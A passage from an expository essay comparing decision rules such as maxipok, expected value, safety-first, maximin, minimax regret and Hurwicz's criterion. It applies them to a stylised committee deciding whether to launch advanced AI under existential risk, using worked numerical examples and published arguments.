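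*b* is hard to estimate. Bostrom infers that natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are unlikely to destroy humanity in the next hundred years, because it has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. But he thinks most existential risk comes from human activity, especially from technologies that humanity has no record of surviving.

He also warns that a risk analysis may itself be mistaken, and that when the estimated risk is very small, most of the real danger may come from that possibility. Suppose a company estimates the risk from launching at 0.5%, but there is a 10% chance that its analysis is badly flawed and the risk is actually 30%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.5%. Someone using maxipok should now refuse to launch, but the correction makes no difference to someone with a cut-off of 90%.

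### Where maxipok and expected value agree

The cut-off under expected value is also *b* when *G* is 1, so the two rules converge as the value of success approaches that of the status quo.

| Value of success relative to the status quo, *G* | Cut-off under expected value | Cut-off under maxipok |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 1.05 | 6.7% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 18% | 2% |
| 10 | 90% | 2% |

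Even if success is only 5% better than the status quo, a person using expected value accepts more than three times as much risk as a person using maxipok.

Maxipok is also not always the more cautious rule. Suppose even a successful launch leaves the world slightly worse, perhaps because a few companies gain too much power, so that *G* is 0.98. Removing the background risk only just makes up for this loss, so someone who maximizes expected value would accept no risk from AI. Someone who follows maxipok would still launch at a risk of 1%, because a slightly worse world is still OK.

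*G* can be close to 1 if the future is as long as Bostrom suggests. If a successful launch gave each of the eight billion people now alive the 1,400 years of life in his later model, but changed nothing for anyone born afterwards, those eight billion would gain about 10¹³ years in total. Compared with a future of 10¹⁸ years, this makes *G* about 1.00001 and raises the cut-off under expected value from 2% to 2.001%. Maxipok is an excellent rule of thumb in that case, and the committee does not need to work out what curing ageing is worth.

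It is a poor approximation if AI also improves the lives of later generations. A 5% improvement in all of those lives gives the 6.7% in the table, and a tenfold improvement gives 90%, however many lives there are. How well the approximation works depends on whether a successful launch makes the long future better or only more likely to happen.

### Safety first for investors

Investment theory had a principle much like maxipok long before Bostrom named his. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed "safety first", the rule that an investor should minimize the probability of ending up below a disaster level, such as the wealth needed to avoid bankruptcy. That same year Harry Markowitz published his method of choosing investments by their average return and its variability. Both approaches explain why investors diversify, but *Comment* (1974), a short journal article on Roy's rule, contrasts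 Markowitz's aim of maximizing expected utility with Roy's aim of economic survival.

Suppose an investor will go bankrupt if she ends up with less than $100,000. One portfolio has a 2% chance of bankrupting her and otherwise pays $110,000. Another has a 3% chance of bankrupting her and otherwise pays $1 million. If she minimizes her chance of bankruptcy, she will choose the first portfolio, just as a person using maxipok would turn down a 3% risk of existential catastrophe from AI when the background risk is 2%.

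The same rule can lead to reckless bets. If a savings account is certain to leave the investor with only $92,000, and therefore bankrupt, the rule favors a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of $100,000 and a 90% chance of nothing. Browne (1999) points out in *The Risks and Rewards of Minimizing Shortfall Probability* that minimizing the chance of falling short of a goal is the same as maximizing the chance of reaching it. He finds that such strategies have attractive features but also carry substantial investment risk.

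According to *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012), Roy's own rule also required the investor's expected final wealth to be no lower than the disaster level. The lottery ticket fails that test, since its expected payout is $10,000. Without the requirement, investors who minimize the chance of disaster can borrow heavily to try to reach a target. Maxipok has no such requirement, so a person using it would launch at a 99.9% risk of catastrophe if refraining were certain to end in one.

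A gamble of this kind can be sensible for poor farmers. Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, studies rice growers in the Philippines who need a certain income to avoid severe losses. A family that has to sell its water buffalo, for instance, may be unable to prepare its land and may then lose the land. Roumasset rejects the common assumption among economists that fear of such losses keeps poor farmers from using fertilizer, and notes that desperate farmers may find a new technique safer than a traditional one that is unlikely to bring in enough.

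His version of safety first also uses expected profit. The farmer first discards every technique whose risk of disaster is above an acceptable level, then picks the most profitable of the rest. If no technique is safe enough, the farmer picks the one with the lowest risk. A committee could treat AI the same way. If it accepted risks of up to 5%, launching, with a 4% risk, and refraining, with a 2% risk, would both pass, and the committee would launch because launching has the higher expected value. If it accepted only 1%, neither option would pass and it would choose refraining, which has the lower risk, as under maxipok.

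Another way to combine the two concerns is to assign a fixed penalty to disaster. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, uses a result of Markowitz's about investors who care only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin. If these investors also accept the standard axioms of expected utility, they must act as if they subtracted a fixed amount from their wealth whenever it fell below the survival level.

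Let *k* be that penalty in the shared example. Launching scores 10(1 − *p*) − *kp* and refraining scores 0.98 − 0.02*k*, so the cut-off for *p* is (9.02 + 0.02*k*)/(10 + *k*). This is about 10% if *k* is 100 and 2.9% if *k* is 1,000. As *k* grows, the cut-off approaches maxipok's 2% without reaching it.

Subtracting 100 for catastrophe has the same effect as using plain expected value and valuing catastrophe at −100. The committee member who rejects a risk just above 10% may therefore be using plain expected value and giving extinction a very low value. We need maxipok or a similar rule to explain the refusal only if the member would still refuse however large *G* became.

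### What counts as OK

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers much more than extinction. It includes *permanent stagnation*, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity (close to the greatest possible productivity and control over nature). It also includes *flawed realization*, in which humanity reaches maturity but in a dismal and irreparable way, and *subsequent ruination*, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them. Technological maturity matters so much to him because it could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives.

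One of his examples of stagnation is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI might require something similar, or might leave humanity without a tool it needs to progress. If the ban had a 30% chance of causing permanent stagnation and there were no other dangers, someone using maxipok would accept any AI risk below 30%. With the 2% background risk as well, the cut-off would be about 31%. If the ban were certain to cause stagnation, the cut-off would rise to 100%, and the rule that sounded so cautious would favour launching at almost any odds. (A ban that people can lift later is a different option, since a delay need not become permanent.)

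The wide definition can also count against launching. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, describes a case in which AI takes control from humanity but keeps people alive, much as people conserve giant pandas. Humanity would not be extinct, but the outcome would still be an existential catastrophe if the future had almost no value. A committee that counts only extinction therefore underestimates both *p* and *b* in Bostrom's sense, and correcting both estimates could favour either option.

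The boundary also makes the cut-off unstable. Suppose that, in the shared example, a loss of potential counts as "drastic" if it exceeds 90%, and that refraining would leave the world as it is for ever. If success is worth 10 and the status quo is worth 1.1, the status quo counts as OK and the maxipok cut-off is 2%. If the status quo is worth 0.9, it counts as a catastrophe and the cut-off is 100%. The same change moves the expected-value cut-off only from 89% to 91%.

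The shared example avoids this by stipulating that the status quo is OK. A real committee would have to decide whether it is, and that would require much the same judgement about the value of success that maxipok seemed to make unnecessary.

### The Dichotomy assumption

A sharp boundary does little harm if few likely futures lie near it. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) call this assumption Dichotomy and argue that it is probably false. William MacAskill is a philosopher known for his work on longtermism, the view that the effects of today's decisions on the distant future matter most. He and Guive Assadi accept this view for the sake of argument, so their objection to maxipok does not depend on rejecting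 the longtermism behind it.

*Beyond Existential Risk* is the full version of their argument, and in it they split the effect of an action into two parts. Let *P*₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe under some baseline action, and *K*₀ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Let *P*₁ and *K*₁ be the same quantities for the action under consideration. If catastrophe is worth 0, the action changes expected value by

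(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first term is the existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is the trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe.

If launching at a 10% risk is the action and refraining is the baseline, the existential impact is (0.90 − 0.98) × 1, or −0.08, and the trajectory impact is 0.90 × (10 − 1), or 8.1. Their sum, 8.02, is the difference between the expected values of launching (9) and refraining (0.98). The committee member who votes to launch counts both impacts, while the member who follows maxipok counts only the existential impact.

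Forethought's paper then restates maxipok as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best in total impact is also close to near-best in existential impact. For example, "near-best" could mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88%. If the claim is true, people who want to do the most good can concentrate on existential risk without giving up much total impact.

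This would be true if Dichotomy and two further assumptions held. Dichotomy is the claim that nearly all the probability lies in one cluster of futures with almost no value and another with very high value, and that no action can move the future outside those clusters. The further assumptions are that people can change the probability of catastrophe by a meaningful amount, and that differences among the good futures (or among the bad ones) are tiny compared with the difference between good and bad. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons for believing Dichotomy.

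Perhaps any civilization that becomes good enough keeps improving until it is close to the best possible. Bostrom has suggested that many such civilizations would approach "the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. They object that an immortal dictator who controlled the whole world might discover what is morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

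Wealth might lead even selfish people to do good. Someone who already owned a few galaxies would gain little comfort from another, but could always use it to do more for a moral cause. Even a weak desire to do good would then lead them to spend nearly everything on it. But people can also have selfish desires that can never be fully satisfied, such as living as long as possible, or can spend their galaxies on a mistaken cause, such as the endless temples to a favoured god that MacAskill and Assadi imagine.

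If there is a ceiling on how good the future can be, and most civilizations that survive come close to it, then good futures are all about equally good. This idea has some common-sense support. MacAskill and Assadi describe a world of a hundred billion happy, free people with very little suffering, and doubt that any better future could justify a 99.9% chance of extinction to reach it. In the shared example, a ceiling just above the status quo would bring *G* close to 1, where maxipok and expected value agree.

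A ceiling on value supports maxipok only if it is neither too high nor too low. If it is too high, most futures fall well short of it. If the world has already come close to it, saving the future adds little. Value also has no obvious floor, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. With a low ceiling and no floor, a tiny chance of a vast hell could make human survival bad in expectation. Anyone who believed this would have a reason to promote extinction, the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

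The **extremity of the best** is the possibility that the most valuable way to use matter and energy is over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. If so, futures in which resources are used this way would be enormously good, and all others would be close to worthless by comparison.

The evidence about human experience is mixed. MacAskill and Assadi cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived light, sound and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which suggests that intensity levels off. They also ask whether you would exchange ten years as good as the best moments of your life for three days of the best possible experience, followed by years that feel like nothing. Three days is less than a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who refuses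 probably does not think that the best possible experience is a thousand times better. However, people did not evolve to feel as much joy as possible, so their reactions may be a poor guide, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

Even if the best use of resources is vastly better than the rest, different groups may divide the resources. If one group turns 30% of the reachable universe to the best use and the others waste their share, the future has about 30% of its possible value, which is in neither cluster. People today could raise that 30% to 31% by giving better values a little more influence. This argument is strongest when there are only a few groups. With thousands of them, good and bad choices might average out to a total that nobody could predictably change, and it would again matter most that civilization survives long enough to divide the universe.

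MacAskill and Assadi's last argument is that people should be uncertain whether Dichotomy is true, and averaging a two-cluster distribution with a spread-out one leaves some probability in the middle. They acknowledge that if the stakes are far higher when Dichotomy is true, that possibility could dominate the average. They answer that the same reasoning would give even more weight to theories with still higher stakes, with no natural stopping point. The worry is fair, but it also applies to Bostrom's argument for maxipok, whose most dramatic result comes from assigning a 1% chance to 10⁵⁴ years of life.

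### Can maxipok make the future worse?

MacAskill and Assadi give a case in which they think following maxipok does harm. In it, small terrorist groups can make bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the world's governments are considering whether to form a strong world government. This government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making civilization 5% less valuable at all future times.

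A follower of maxipok would choose the world government, since it is certain to avoid extinction. But if a free future is worth 1, forming the government has an expected value of 0.95 and refusing has one of 0.99. Forming it has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05. By expected value, the government would be worth forming only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

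A defender of maxipok can question how the example describes world government. Authoritarian world governments can become much worse than their founders intended, and a stable totalitarian regime that never ends would itself be an existential catastrophe. If forming the government carried more than a 1% chance of that, maxipok would rule it out too. The rule can therefore cover more of what people fear from world government than the example suggests. But the example still works for anyone who accepts its figures, because a safe world can be 5% worse and still count as an OK outcome.

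The more important reply is that MacAskill and Assadi argue against a much stronger version of maxipok than its supporters held. Bostrom called it a rule of thumb, which is useful if it usually leads to better decisions than the alternatives, even if it has exceptions. To show that altruists should drop it, a critic would need another rule that people can follow and that does better on average. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers a candidate, which is to work on "grand challenges", decisions that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, such as those about the rights of digital beings or the ownership of space. But MacAskill and Assadi do not show that people who try to estimate such effects will do more good than people who concentrate on preventing catastrophe.

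Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. Governments with opposed values can all want to avoid the end of the world, while any attempt to steer the future towards better values raises the question of whose values to promote. Maxipok leaves that question open, which by itself gives the rule some value.

These replies help donors and governments looking for shared priorities more than they help the committee. A donor who follows maxipok may miss a few good projects. The committee, however, faces a single decision in which success is assumed to be ten times as good as the status quo, and maxipok ignores such differences between good futures. To defend a 2% cut-off, committee members would need to argue that *G* is actually close to 1, or that no gain can make up for a higher risk of catastrophe. The first argument is about values, and the second abandons the expected-value reasoning from which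 Bostrom derived the rule.

### Whether other changes last

Maxipok might still be justified without Dichotomy if only existential catastrophes had permanent effects. Wars, dictatorships and moral movements might matter a great deal for centuries, but their effects would then fade, leaving the distant future much as it would have been anyway. MacAskill and Assadi call this view persistence skepticism.

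The world-government case would change completely if the 5% loss were temporary. If it lasted for a thousand years out of a billion, it would reduce the future's value by only one twenty-millionth, and removing a 1% risk of extinction would be worth 200,000 times as much. If the loss had a probability *q* of lasting for ever and otherwise faded quickly, the government would be a mistake only if *q* exceeded 20%.

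MacAskill and Assadi argue that even complete persistence skepticism would not support maxipok. It would instead support maximizing the chance that civilization survives. These aims differ because many existential catastrophes would leave a civilization in place. If an AI killed every human and built its own society, the civilization that humans began would continue. Someone who cared only about that civilization's survival would therefore have little reason to work on AI alignment, which many supporters of maxipok consider the most urgent task.

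MacAskill and Assadi also think that changes other than catastrophes can last. An AI system that enforces a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and compare its current goals with the originals, so it would not drift as human institutions do. Space settlement could have a similar effect, because the first group to reach a star system might keep it indefinitely if defenders can hold off much stronger attackers. They judge that values, institutions or the distribution of power are at least as likely to become locked in this century as humanity is to go extinct.

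That estimate is a judgement about technologies that do not yet exist, and no human institution has lasted anywhere near a billion years. An AI enforcer would also keep learning about the world and might come to interpret its constitution in ways its makers never intended. Still, the world-government case requires only a 20% chance of permanence.

Lock-in could raise or lower the committee's cut-off. If a successful launch permanently spread freedom and good government, *G* could be well above 1, and by expected value the committee could accept a risk far above the 2% that maxipok allows. If it permanently handed power to whoever controlled the system, *G* could fall below 0.98, and the committee should refuse to launch even if the chance of an existential catastrophe were zero.

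## Maximin and minimax regret: choosing without probabilities

Expected value and maxipok both need an estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. A committee that regards every such estimate as a guess may want a rule that doesn't need one. The two most prominent such rules, according to *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), are maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald focused on, and minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951.

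Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest possible shortfall from the best choice. With *w*(*c*, *s*) for the value of option *c* in state *s*, Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, give formulas that amount to this:

Maximin: choose the *c* with the highest value of min over *s* of *w*(*c*, *s*)

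Minimax regret: choose the *c* with the lowest value of max over *s* of [max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*)]

The term in square brackets is the *regret* of option *c* in state *s*, meaning how much better the best option for that state would have done. If we leave out background risk for now, the shared example has only two states.

| | AI is safe | AI is unsafe | Worst value | Largest regret |
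|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 10 (regret 0) | 0 (regret 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Refrain | 1 (regret 9) | 1 (regret 0) | 1 | 9 |

A committee using maximin compares the worst values, 0 for launching and 1 for refraining, and refrains. It would do so whether the chance of unsafe AI were 90% or one in a trillion, because *p* matters only for whether the unsafe state counts as possible, so the cut-off is zero. A committee using minimax regret compares the largest regrets, 1 for launching and 9 for refraining, and launches unless catastrophe is certain.

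People sometimes confuse the two rules, as Manski notes, but they lead to the same choice only in special cases. Under maximin, the committee compares only the worst outcomes, so it would refrain even if success were worth a million. Under minimax regret, it compares the options separately in each state. It can lose at most 1, the value of the status quo, by launching, but it can miss out on 9 by refraining, so it launches.

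The committee using minimax regret launches whenever *G*, the value of success relative to the status quo, is above 2. Someone using expected value would do the same if *p* were 50%. With two options and two states, minimax regret always favours the option with the higher simple average across the states. A committee that chose the rule because it had no basis for any probability would therefore act as if the risk were 50%. Sunstein considers it essentially arbitrary to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely, and that criticism applies here.

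### What counts as a loss

Minimax regret is attractive because a choice with small maximum regret is close to the best choice in every state. In the shared example, launching is never worse than the best choice by more than 1. But that 1 is the entire value of the world as it is, and it looks like a small loss only because the example makes success worth ten times as much.

Suppose the committee scores catastrophe at −20 instead of 0, because it counts the deaths of billions of people as a harm and not only as the end of something good. Launching an unsafe system then loses 21, while refraining from launching a safe one still loses 9. A committee using minimax regret now refrains at any *p* above zero. It switches from launching to refraining when the score for catastrophe falls below −8. Changing the score from 0 to −20 lowers the cut-off from 90% to 30% under expected value, and from almost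 100% to zero under minimax regret.

The choice also depends on which losses count as regret. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies minimax regret to 13 possible technologies and measures regret in percentage points of catastrophe probability. Every plan must meet a budget and a 12-month deadline, so a plan's regret does not include missed benefits. If our committee measured regret this way, minimax regret would be as strict as maximin, because launching an unsafe system would have a regret of 100 points and not launching a safe one would have none.

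When a planner can divide a population between two treatments, Manski finds that minimax regret favours a mixture, while maximin still assigns everyone to the same treatment. With the payoffs in the shared example, the mixture would be 90% launching and 10% refraining. Such a split could be sensible for a new drug that harms only the people who take it, but it is impossible for a system that might end humanity, because launching it would expose everyone to the risk.

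### Hurwicz's mixture of best and worst

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that uses both the best and the worst outcome of each option. The decision maker picks a weight, α, between 0 and 1, and gives each option the score

α × (worst value) + (1 − α) × (best value)

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) calls α the pessimism index. At α = 1 the rule is maximin, and at α = 0 it is *maximax*, which picks the option with the best possible outcome. In the shared example without background risk, launching scores 10(1 − α) and refraining scores 1, so the committee launches if α is below 0.9.

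This equals the expected-value cut-off without background risk, because α replaces *p* in the formula. However, α is the weight a person wants to give the worst case, and safety tests cannot show that it should be 0.85 rather than 0.95. The choice of rule can matter even more when there are several options. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* gives a payoff table with four options in which maximin, maximax, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule with α = 0.5 each rank a different option first.

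*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, explains why Hurwicz thought that people who know nothing about probabilities should ignore every outcome between the best and the worst. One option might be worth 0, 0 and 10 in three possible states, and another 10, 10 and 0. Each option has the same value in the first two states, so merging those states should not matter. The options are then worth (0, 10) and (10, 0), and someone with no idea of the probabilities has no reason to prefer either, so the original options must be equally good too. If it also doesn't matter which state has which value, we can reorder the second option as 0, 10 and 10. An option that is disastrous in two states out of three is therefore as good as one that is disastrous in only one.

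Yet an option worth 0, 10 and 10 dominates one worth 0, 0 and 10, because it is at least as good in every state and better in one. As the post notes, Hurwicz's assumptions become inconsistent if we also require that a dominant option be preferred. A reader of the post concluded that people who refuse to assign probabilities have no principled way to weigh the cases between the best and the worst.

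Most AI safety work falls into the cases in the middle. Suppose an off switch would restore the status quo in some of the states where AI is unsafe but would fail in others. Launching with the switch and launching without it have the same worst case, so they tie under maximin. They also tie under minimax regret, since each can still lose 1. If the switch slightly reduced the value of success, from 10 to 9.99, a committee using Hurwicz's rule with any α below 1 would leave it out. Under all three rules, making a catastrophe less likely counts for nothing unless it eliminates the worst case.

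### When refraining can also end in extinction

If we add the background risk back to the example, refraining can also end in an existential catastrophe. Both options then have a worst value of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. They would still tie if the background risk were one in a billion instead of 2%.

Bostrom uses this feature of maximin to distinguish it from maxipok. He points out that nobody can eliminate existential risk completely, since a collapse of the vacuum that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach Earth at any moment. Extinction is therefore a possible outcome of every option, so under maximin people should choose whatever is best assuming extinction is about to happen. They should all "start partying as if there were no tomorrow", a conclusion Bostrom calls tempting but implausible.

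One could try to break the tie by comparing the second-worst states, then the third-worst, and so on. Over the four states of the shared example, launching is worth 0, 0, 10 and 10, and refraining is worth 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the tie-break favours launching. But if the committee distinguishes two ways for AI to be unsafe, such as deceiving its operators and being stolen by terrorists, there are six states. Launching is worth 0 in four of them and refraining is worth 0 in three, so the tie-break now favours refraining, even though the committee has only described the same danger in more detail.

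A better reply to Bostrom is to use probabilities where they exist and maximin only where they don't. If the committee knows that the background risk is 2%, it can average that risk into the value of refraining, which becomes 0.98 whether or not AI is safe. Launching still has a worst value of 0, so a committee using maximin refrains. But on Bostrom's view, much of the background risk may also be impossible to estimate precisely, so the committee would have to accept a probability estimate for engineered pandemics while rejecting every such estimate for AI.

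The way the committee handles background risk also affects the other rules.

| Rule | No background risk | Other catastrophes listed as states | 2% background risk averaged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Refrain | Tie | Refrain |
| Minimax regret, catastrophe worth 0 | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| Minimax regret, catastrophe worth −20 | Refrain | Launch | Refrain |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | Launch | Launch | Launch |
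| Hurwicz, α = 0.95 | Refrain | Launch | Refrain |

In the middle column, no rule favours refraining. Even if catastrophe is worth −20, a committee using minimax regret launches, because refraining could mean missing a safe AI system that would have prevented some other catastrophe. The regret would then be 30, compared with 21 for launching an unsafe system. Making catastrophe worse raises both numbers equally, so launching still has the smaller maximum regret. A committee that expects AI to end other dangers can therefore decide to launch even if those dangers are extremely unlikely.

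### Rawls's three conditions

The best-known defence of maximin comes from political philosophy. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He argues that they should follow maximin and choose the principles that make the worst position as good as possible. But he also says that the rule "is not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". He considers it plausible in situations with three features, and most plausible when all three are present to the highest degree.

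Rawls requires that people lack usable probabilities, with knowledge of the likelihoods "impossible, or at best extremely insecure". He thinks scepticism about them is especially appropriate when people must justify a fundamental decision to others. A decision to launch advanced AI on behalf of humanity fits this description well, given Hinton's range of 1% to 99%. The condition would no longer hold if safety research showed that the risk was certainly below one in a million, even if the committee could not say exactly how far below.

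The alternatives to the safe option must include outcomes that people can hardly accept. Extinction clearly qualifies. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons argue that the people in Rawls's thought experiment would care greatly about reducing existential risk, and would therefore have reason to reject his guarantee of equal political liberty, since democracy may not always minimize that risk. Rawls included the guarantee to protect people from intolerable outcomes, so if Porter and Gibbons are right, avoiding one such outcome may require accepting a greater chance of another. The same problem arises for AI when refraining carries a background risk of extinction.

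Finally, people must care very little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees them. Most of the dispute over AI concerns this condition. It fails in the shared example because success is worth ten times as much as the status quo. A comfortable person who expects AI mainly to let them consume more might meet it. Someone with a fatal disease that AI might cure would not, and also has no satisfactory minimum to protect.

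A defender of maximin could argue, as some of Jones's calculations suggest, that value has a ceiling not far above present life in rich countries. If *G* were 1.01, people would gain little by launching. But without background risk, the expected-value cut-off would then be only about 1%, and both rules would lead to the same choice for any risk above that. This condition makes maximin plausible largely by bringing its choices into line with those of expected value.

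Rawls acknowledges that maximin becomes irrational when the possible gains are large enough. Suppose one option gives either 0 or *n*, and another gives either 1/*n* or 1. A person using maximin takes the second option for every *n*, even when *n* is a million and they give up a possible million to guarantee a millionth. Rawls replies that such choices do not arise between real social institutions, where the gains of the better-off are tied to those of the worst-off. No similar limit applies to AI, since a launch could bring enormous benefits or none at all.

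### Everyday risks, miracles and new dangers

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) asks you to imagine living in New York with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin you must stay in New York, however safe the plane and however good the job. For the same reason, you could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi concludes that it is extremely irrational to let behaviour depend entirely on possible misfortunes, regardless of how unlikely they are.

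People have good evidence about the safety of flights and bridges, so these examples don't meet Rawls's condition about probabilities and don't refute his limited claim. Harsanyi also has to assume that you have no chance of dying if you stay in New York. Without that assumption, death is the worst outcome of both jobs and maximin produces a tie, as it did for AI with background risk. Someone who followed the rule strictly would then have no reason to stay at home or to look before crossing the street.

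Harsanyi's more general objection is harder to answer. As evidence about AI accumulates, the possible risk might shrink from 50% to 1% and then to one in a billion. A committee using maximin would keep refusing until the risk was exactly zero. Defenders who say that people should switch to expected value once they know enough need to explain how much is enough, and Rawls's conditions give no threshold. Harsanyi grants that maximin is sometimes reasonable, but only where its choices are about as good as those of expected utility.

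Economists have also objected that only infinitely risk-averse people would use maximin. Sunstein thinks this is a mistake when people face pure Knightian uncertainty, because infinite risk aversion is an extreme response to probabilities, and they have none. He accepts a version of the objection for bounded uncertainty, because maximin may require people to prevent a terrible outcome at enormous cost even when they know its probability is between 0.02% and 0.05%.

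Sunstein himself objects that people may give up too much to eliminate a worst case. He grants that they should pay a dollar to remove a danger of unknown probability, but thinks this case is too trivial to support maximin in real disputes. Precautions can be very burdensome. To eliminate the worst case in every pandemic, governments might have to keep people at home indefinitely. He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser but still terrible hazards, some with a 90% chance of occurring. If it follows maximin, it might spend everything on one possible catastrophe and have nothing left for the highly likely harms.

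Precautions can also prevent extraordinary benefits, which Sunstein calls "miracles". He describes a technology whose net benefits would be $2 billion a year at best and −$10 million at worst, with unknown probabilities. A regulator using maximin would ban it to avoid the small loss. Sunstein suggests that something like maximax may be better when options have similar worst cases and one has a much better best case. If refraining from AI can also end in extinction, the shared example fits this description, and his suggestion favours launching.

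The third problem is that a precaution may create uncertain dangers of its own. A worldwide ban on advanced AI, for instance, might push development into secret military programmes. If the worst case under a ban is as bad as the worst case without one, maximin ranks the two policies equally.

These objections led Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, to call the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive under some conditions. In his 2024 article, he partly defends it because he thinks regulators can often judge how bad the worst case is and what they would lose by avoiding it, even if they cannot estimate probabilities. Maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding it requires giving up little. When people face a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability and cannot prudently wait to learn more, he finds strong protective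 measures reasonable, even though they may turn out to be excessive.

This defence is sensible, but it replaces maximin with a comparison of losses that resembles minimax regret. The regulator is no longer looking only at worst cases, but weighing how much worse the worst case would be without the precaution against how much the precaution would give up. In the shared example, the worst case would be 1 worse without the precaution, or 21 worse if catastrophe is worth −20, and the precaution would give up 9. Under this comparison, the committee's view of how bad extinction is matters more than its preference for caution.

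### Which states are on the list

Without probabilities, the choice depends heavily on which states are on the list. Maximin led to launching when the list contained only safe AI, to refraining when it included unsafe AI, and to a tie when it included other catastrophes. Suppose we add a state in which a dictator builds the system after the committee refrains, with a value of −5. Refraining then has the worse worst case, so a committee using maximin launches. Someone can therefore change the committee's decision by persuading it that a scenario is possible, even if they cannot persuade it that the scenario is likely.

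Dominitz and Manski now consider it too rigid to class every state as either possible or impossible. They propose giving each state a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1, an idea from fuzzy set theory, in which something can belong to a set partly. Unlike probabilities, the degrees need not add up to 1, so a committee can take one scenario more seriously without taking another less seriously. In their version of minimax regret, the committee multiplies each option's regret in each state by that state's degree of membership, then compares the options by their largest weighted regret.

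Suppose, again without background risk, that catastrophe is worth −20 and safe AI has a membership of 1. If unsafe AI has a membership of *m*, the largest weighted regret is 21*m* for launching and 9 for refraining, so the committee launches if *m* is below about 0.43. A far-fetched danger is no longer enough on its own to determine whether the committee launches, which is a clear improvement on the ordinary rule.

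But odds of 0.43 to 1 are equivalent to a probability of 30%, which is the expected-value cut-off when catastrophe is worth −20. With two options and two states, using degrees of membership leads to the same choices as using probabilities. The choices can differ when there are more states, because an expected value adds up the losses across states while minimax regret uses only the largest. Even so, a committee that cannot say whether *p* is 10% or 40% may find it just as hard to say whether *m* is 0.1 or 0.6. Dominitz and Manski say the main open question is how useful the concept is to real decision makers, and they plan to study how such people would assign the degrees.

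The same approach often fails for maximin. Multiplying a positive value by a small degree of membership brings it closer to zero, so an unlikely good outcome can count as the worst case. Suppose that in a far-fetched state with a membership of 0.01, refraining turns out very well and is worth 5. Its weighted value is 0.05, which makes it the worst case for refraining. If every value is positive, even a state with a membership of zero affects the choice, because every option then has a weighted worst value of zero. Dominitz and Manski therefore drop maximin from the rest of their analysis.

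They also add a *residual state*, a "none of the above" entry for possibilities that nobody has described. They illustrate the need for it with a model of how the US Federal Reserve learned about inflation from 1960 onwards. The economists who built the model had to specify what the Federal Reserve believed at the end of 1959 about three theories of the economy, and they gave a probability of 1% to each of the two that did not yet exist. People deciding about advanced AI may likewise be missing the theory that turns out to be true.

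Nobody can know how good each option would be in the undescribed residual state, but Dominitz and Manski suggest setting limits on the difference in value between the options. Suppose the committee scores every listed catastrophe at 0 but thinks an unforeseen consequence of launching could be as bad as −20, while refraining would still be worth 1. Launching then has a regret of up to 21 in the residual state. If that state has a membership of 0.5, the weighted regret is 10.5, which is more than the maximum regret of 9 from refraining, so the committee refrains. At a membership of 0.4, the weighted regret is 8.4 and the committee launches.

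This makes precise the worry that the worst dangers of AI are ones no one has thought of, and it offers one justification for a precautionary principle. It assumes that surprises would mostly count against launching, which is plausible if the status quo is familiar and the AI system is not. But if launching could also bring unforeseen benefits, or refraining could leave humanity exposed to an unforeseen danger that AI would have prevented, the committee has to include those possibilities too. With a membership of 0.5, an unforeseen advantage of more than 21 for launching would outweigh the possible loss of 21 and reverse the decision again.

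## The precautionary principle and fixed risk limits

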